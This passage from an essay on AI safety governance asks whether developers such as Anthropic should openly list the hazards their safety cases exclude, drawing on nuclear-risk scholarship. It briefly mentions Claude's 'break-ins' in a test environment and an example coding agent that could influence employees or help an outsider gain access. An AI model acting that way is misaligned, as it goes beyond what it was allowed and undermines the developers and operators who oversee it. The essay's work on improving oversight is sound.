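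The history of nuclear power gives reason to doubt the third premise. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) describes the reception of a 1975 American study that calculated the probability of reactor accidents from the failure rates of individual parts. A panel of safety experts working for Congress criticised the study's data and methods in 1977. The next year, a group sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that such studies did not emphasise their uncertainties enough. The Commission conceded that the study's overall risk figure was unreliable, yet the method became central to how the Commission regulates reactors. Later studies updated the models but still assumed that analysts could calculate the probability of an accident.

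AI developers do sometimes respond to objections, as when Anthropic revised its sabotage report enough for METR to drop eight of them. Disclosure may also help before any outsider reads the document. Karnofsky says that when Anthropic staff consider changing the classifiers that block dangerous requests, somebody often points out that they would have to explain the change in their next public report. This is one employee's account of his own company, but disclosure could plausibly help in this way even if the second premise fails.

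The third premise still looks the weakest. Developers have been fairly willing to clarify a definition or improve an argument, but much less willing to cover a hazard they had excluded. Anthropic did not restore the narrower insider exclusion after Greenblatt's criticism, and its policy still has no threshold for hacking.

Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders can check 80% of exclusions, that someone checks half of those, and that the developer responds properly to 20% of the resulting criticisms. Then only 8% of exclusions lead to an improvement. Wording every exclusion clearly enough to check would raise this to 10%, while responding properly to half of the criticisms would raise it to 20%.

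### The case against

Critics of disclosure can argue that a stated exclusion makes a document more reassuring than it should be. Their premises are:

1. Readers take a stated limit as a sign that somebody has settled the matter.
2. Nobody becomes responsible for the hazard beyond the limit.
3. People who rely on the document remember its conclusion and not its limits.

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody had experience of handling. The US postal service planned how to deliver mail after a nuclear war, and oil executives promised to collect ten million gallons of oil spilled at sea. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents". To make them credible, experts had to rework the past to appear to have relevant experience. The plans had no chance of success, but Clarke argued that they served organisations and the public as "symbols of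 control, order, and stability".

A scope section could have a similar effect, because readers who see that a company has carefully defined what its safety argument covers may infer that whatever it leaves out is minor. The comparison has limits, because AI developers run real tests and sometimes restrict models as a result, while Clarke was describing plans that could not work.

Clarke concludes that society would be safer if organisations frankly admitted what they cannot control. An exclusion can be such an admission, as in "We cannot stop a skilled insider from stealing this model." But "Sophisticated insiders are out of scope" doesn't admit this, because it could also mean that the company has chosen not to try to stop them or thinks they are unlikely to steal anything.

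Downer's study is more direct evidence for the second premise. A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of assumptions, such as the height of the worst flood, that its designers and assessors work from. After the Fukushima disaster, defenders of nuclear power pointed out that the tsunami had been "beyond design basis". The American Nuclear Society suggested that the outcome "could actually be considered a 'success'", given the scale of a disaster the original design had not taken into account.

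On this view, the engineers built what the specification required and the assessors correctly judged the plant against it, so nobody is accountable for the specification itself. Downer accepts that this excuses many of the individual engineers, but argues that it does not excuse the assessment, because deciding which floods to consider is part of assessing the risk.

People were also badly prepared for a meltdown because they had believed it would not happen. Fukushima's workers borrowed torches from nearby homes to read the gauges, and some of their radiation meters could not display high enough levels. According to the plant's former safety manager, the emergency plans did not mention cooling a reactor with seawater. American regulators had written guidelines for such accidents, but training in them was voluntary and operators did not have to show that they knew them.

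Exclusions don't always have this effect, because developers sometimes pass a hazard to another team or company. But it's reasonable to assume the second premise unless the developer names the recipient and the recipient has agreed to take the hazard on.

Downer describes another way to excuse a failed assessment, which he calls the compliance defence. Assessors assume that people will maintain and operate a plant properly, and after an accident they blame whoever broke the rules. Downer replies that people always break some rules and that no set of rules covers every situation. An assessor who ignores this makes the same kind of mistake as one who misjudges how often earthquakes happen.

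Anthropic made a similar defence when it said that its "internal security posture" had not contributed to Claude's break-ins, because this placed the failure in another company's test environment. It was more candid about its contractor platforms, warning that similar gaps might remain. It could have used what Downer calls the redemption defence and said that it had found and fixed the error.

As for the third premise, Downer finds that nuclear experts know the limits of their calculations but mostly discuss them among themselves. A summary of a 2010 meeting between NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission emphasised that all models are wrong, though some are useful, and cautioned on the same page that overly detailed models "may erode decisionmaker confidence". In 2004, the Commission advised avoiding phrases such as "I cannot guarantee" when communicating with the public. Downer does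 not attribute all of this to dishonesty, and argues in a related paper that it is often more fruitful to recognise that complex technical claims are genuinely ambiguous.

Hidden caveats are a reason to state limits more prominently rather than omit them. The case against disclosing an exclusion is strong when a developer puts it in a footnote and leaves the headline claim unchanged, but much weaker when the developer narrows the claim. Analysing a serious hazard is usually better than excluding it, but excluding it openly is probably better than leaving it out silently, since most people in the fault-tree experiments barely noticed what was missing.

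### The case for narrow scope

Anthropic says it wants to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on "our most central measures" against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Karnofsky has defended version 3 at greater length, speaking for himself rather than the company. Together they suggest an argument for keeping such documents narrow:

1. Attention is limited, so a company achieves more by concentrating on a few dangers.
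2. Long lists dilute that attention.
3. Publishing some gaps would help people who want to exploit them.

Karnofsky's best evidence for the first premise is Anthropic's work to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled customers' complaints and requests for exemptions, and worked with the partners who also sell access to the models. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very much like its policy, which made this protection a clear goal for people with other priorities.

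He also worries that Anthropic, by concentrating on preventing the theft of model weights, neglected less exciting improvements to its general security. He isn't sure the work on classifiers was worth all the effort, either. Focus helps a company get things done, but it can focus on the wrong things, and it is more likely to notice this if it has kept a record of what it set aside.

On the second premise, Karnofsky argues that when a policy requires something people find unreasonable, they tend to meet its wording rather than its purpose. Overambitious commitments can also distort judgement. Anthropic's old policy could have forced the company to pause if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had, although he thinks the company's decisions were reasonable.

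This is a persuasive argument against long lists of commitments. But an exclusion does not commit a developer to extra work, and stating it may take only a sentence. Long lists do have another drawback, because readers tend to assign less of the risk to whatever is still missing. A developer could limit this by listing exclusions separately from the hazards it analyses. Anthropic separated parts of its policy in a similar way in version 3. According to Karnofsky, a single table in the old policy served as advice to the industry, a framework for assessing risk and a plan for the company. The new policy has a separate component for each purpose, and a list of exclusions could be another component.

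The third premise is true of some gaps. If a company announced that nobody monitored a particular server at weekends, a thief would know when to attack it. Anthropic has a partial solution for its Risk Reports. It may remove details from the public version to protect public safety, but it promises to acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

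A developer could treat sensitive exclusions the same way, publishing that a gap exists and who is responsible for it but showing the details only to trusted reviewers. This would not work if merely learning that the gap exists gave an attacker a useful idea. The developer might then be right to fix the gap before publishing, provided somebody outside the company knew about the delay.

The argument for narrow scope therefore supports a short list of priorities, but gives developers little reason to keep a short list of exclusions.

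### What makes an exclusion checkable

An exclusion is much easier to check if the developer gives a reason for it, names someone responsible for it, says what would trigger a review, sets an expiry date, and lets outsiders see the evidence. Researchers have proposed versions of all five measures, though mostly for risks or safety cases in general rather than for exclusions.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest rule about reasons for exclusion. A developer could exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Under this rule, Anthropic could not leave hacking out of its priority threats, because no such agreement exists. A company also could not exclude a danger because nobody yet knows how to analyse it.

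That would stop developers from using immature research as an excuse to ignore a potentially large risk. But a company with limited staff might be unable to assess everything, and a rule that nobody can meet encourages the box-ticking Karnofsky describes. A more workable rule would let an exclusion last longer when the reason for it is stronger. Scientific agreement could justify leaving a risk out for years, while a shortage of tests or staff could justify only a few months.

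Campos and colleagues also want a named person to be responsible for managing each risk, and independent auditors to challenge the company's decisions. Naming an owner for an exclusion would be only a formality unless that person had the power to reopen it. If a developer leaves a risk to its customers, the customers need to know that they are responsible for it. In their August 2026 paper on what decision-makers understand, Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers tell customers the conditions under which a safety claim holds and the duties that customers must perform. Suppliers of railway components already give their customers this information.

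Giving each exclusion a reason and an owner does not help with risks the developer never listed, so Campos and colleagues also recommend open-ended red-teaming by staff and outsiders. In their example, a developer might judge a model's biological danger by what it learned in training, then discover that a user can supply the missing knowledge in documents. This is possible when the model has a long context, meaning it can take in a large amount of text at once. The developer would then have to revise its threat model and reassess the risk. They propose that reviewers analyse a finding more thoroughly as evidence of its seriousness grows, and that developers promise not to suppress what outsiders find.

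This would fill a gap in current practice, but it would mainly find dangers that people can discover by probing a model. Red-teamers testing Claude through its public products could have searched for months without learning that contractors were using it with its biological classifiers off.

Barrett and colleagues' proposal is better suited to gaps of that kind. They recommend that a safety case state what is inside the system's boundary, what lies in its environment, what is explicitly out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim is in force. In the trial with a fictional robotics company, the claim covered a coding agent for three months. If the company changed the model, for instance from Gemini 2.5 to a hypothetical Gemini 2.6, the agent would lose permission to merge its code until somebody had revalidated the new version. The expiry date and a model change therefore both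 have consequences even if nobody decides to act.

The proposal requires decision-makers to record what they do not understand. They can leave a gap if their decision does not depend on it. Otherwise they have to resolve it, give good grounds for trusting somebody else's understanding, or treat it as a reason not to decide. People who write scope statements could likewise ask whether their conclusion depends on what they leave out. Anthropic could have asked this about hacking before it drew its cost-benefit conclusion in February.

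Barrett and colleagues also suggest asking whether an argument is coherent only because its authors narrowed the system boundary. In their trial, the team could not make its original argument work until it widened the boundary to include the software development process and the robots' surroundings. It also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a less critical decision to invest in better controls and evidence. When the team compared its work with British guidance on insider threats, it found it had missed several routes to harm, such as the agent influencing employees or helping an outsider gain access to the company's systems.

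The evidence for the method is thin. Four people played roles for 12 weeks, with support from two others, and no real company stood to lose money if they decided against the agent. They also checked their own argument for the false coherence they warn about and found none. Authors might well report that even if the problem existed, so someone else needs to check.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers, who would see a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their opinions. Their listed tasks include judging whether the report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks", but not whether Anthropic identified the right ones, although they are free to comment on that. Karnofsky says suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the organisations that might do the work, and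 government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on particular companies.

Maintaining exclusions would probably take a modest amount of work. If a developer had 30 of them and spent two working days reviewing each one every six months, the reviews would take 120 days a year, about half of one person's time. Investigating any that turned out to matter would take much longer, but the developer should want to know that this work is needed.

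### A vague statement rewritten

In its current policy, Anthropic writes of its threshold for automated research: "For now, our evaluations will focus specifically on AI R&D". It gives reasons, which already makes the statement better than many. But "for now" has no end date, and Anthropic does not say who will decide when to test other fields or what would prompt that decision. A checkable version might read as follows, though the details are invented and Anthropic has made no such commitments.

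| Part | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Apart from a short screening test, we do not assess whether our models can automate research in energy, robotics or weapons development. |
| Reason | We expect models to automate AI research first, and we have better tests for it. We have not estimated the risk in the other fields. |
| Owner | The head of capability testing is responsible for this exclusion and can end it at any time. |
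| Revisit trigger | We will review it within 30 days if a model matches specialists on half of the screening tasks in any of these fields. |
| Expiry date | It ends on 30 June 2027. Unless we publicly renew it with up-to-date reasons, we will no longer describe the overall risk from automated research as low. |
| Outside reader | An independent reviewer will see all the tasks and results, including those on weapons, and will publish an opinion on whether the exclusion is still justified. |

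The screening test is necessary because somebody has to measure a model's ability, at least roughly, before a trigger can be based on it. The test could be a few dozen tasks, with the weapons tasks kept secret. The pass mark of half the tasks is arbitrary, and the reviewer should be able to challenge it.

If the exclusion expires, the company can no longer make a reassuring claim, but it does not have to stop work. A compulsory pause would be a stronger penalty, but it could put the exclusion's owner under the same pressure Karnofsky felt to find that no model had crossed a threshold. Narrowing the conclusion also matches it to the evidence, as safety engineers recommend.

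The company could still renew the exclusion every six months for the same reason. But if it did so three times without developing any new tests, readers could reasonably doubt that it ever intended to look at the other fields.
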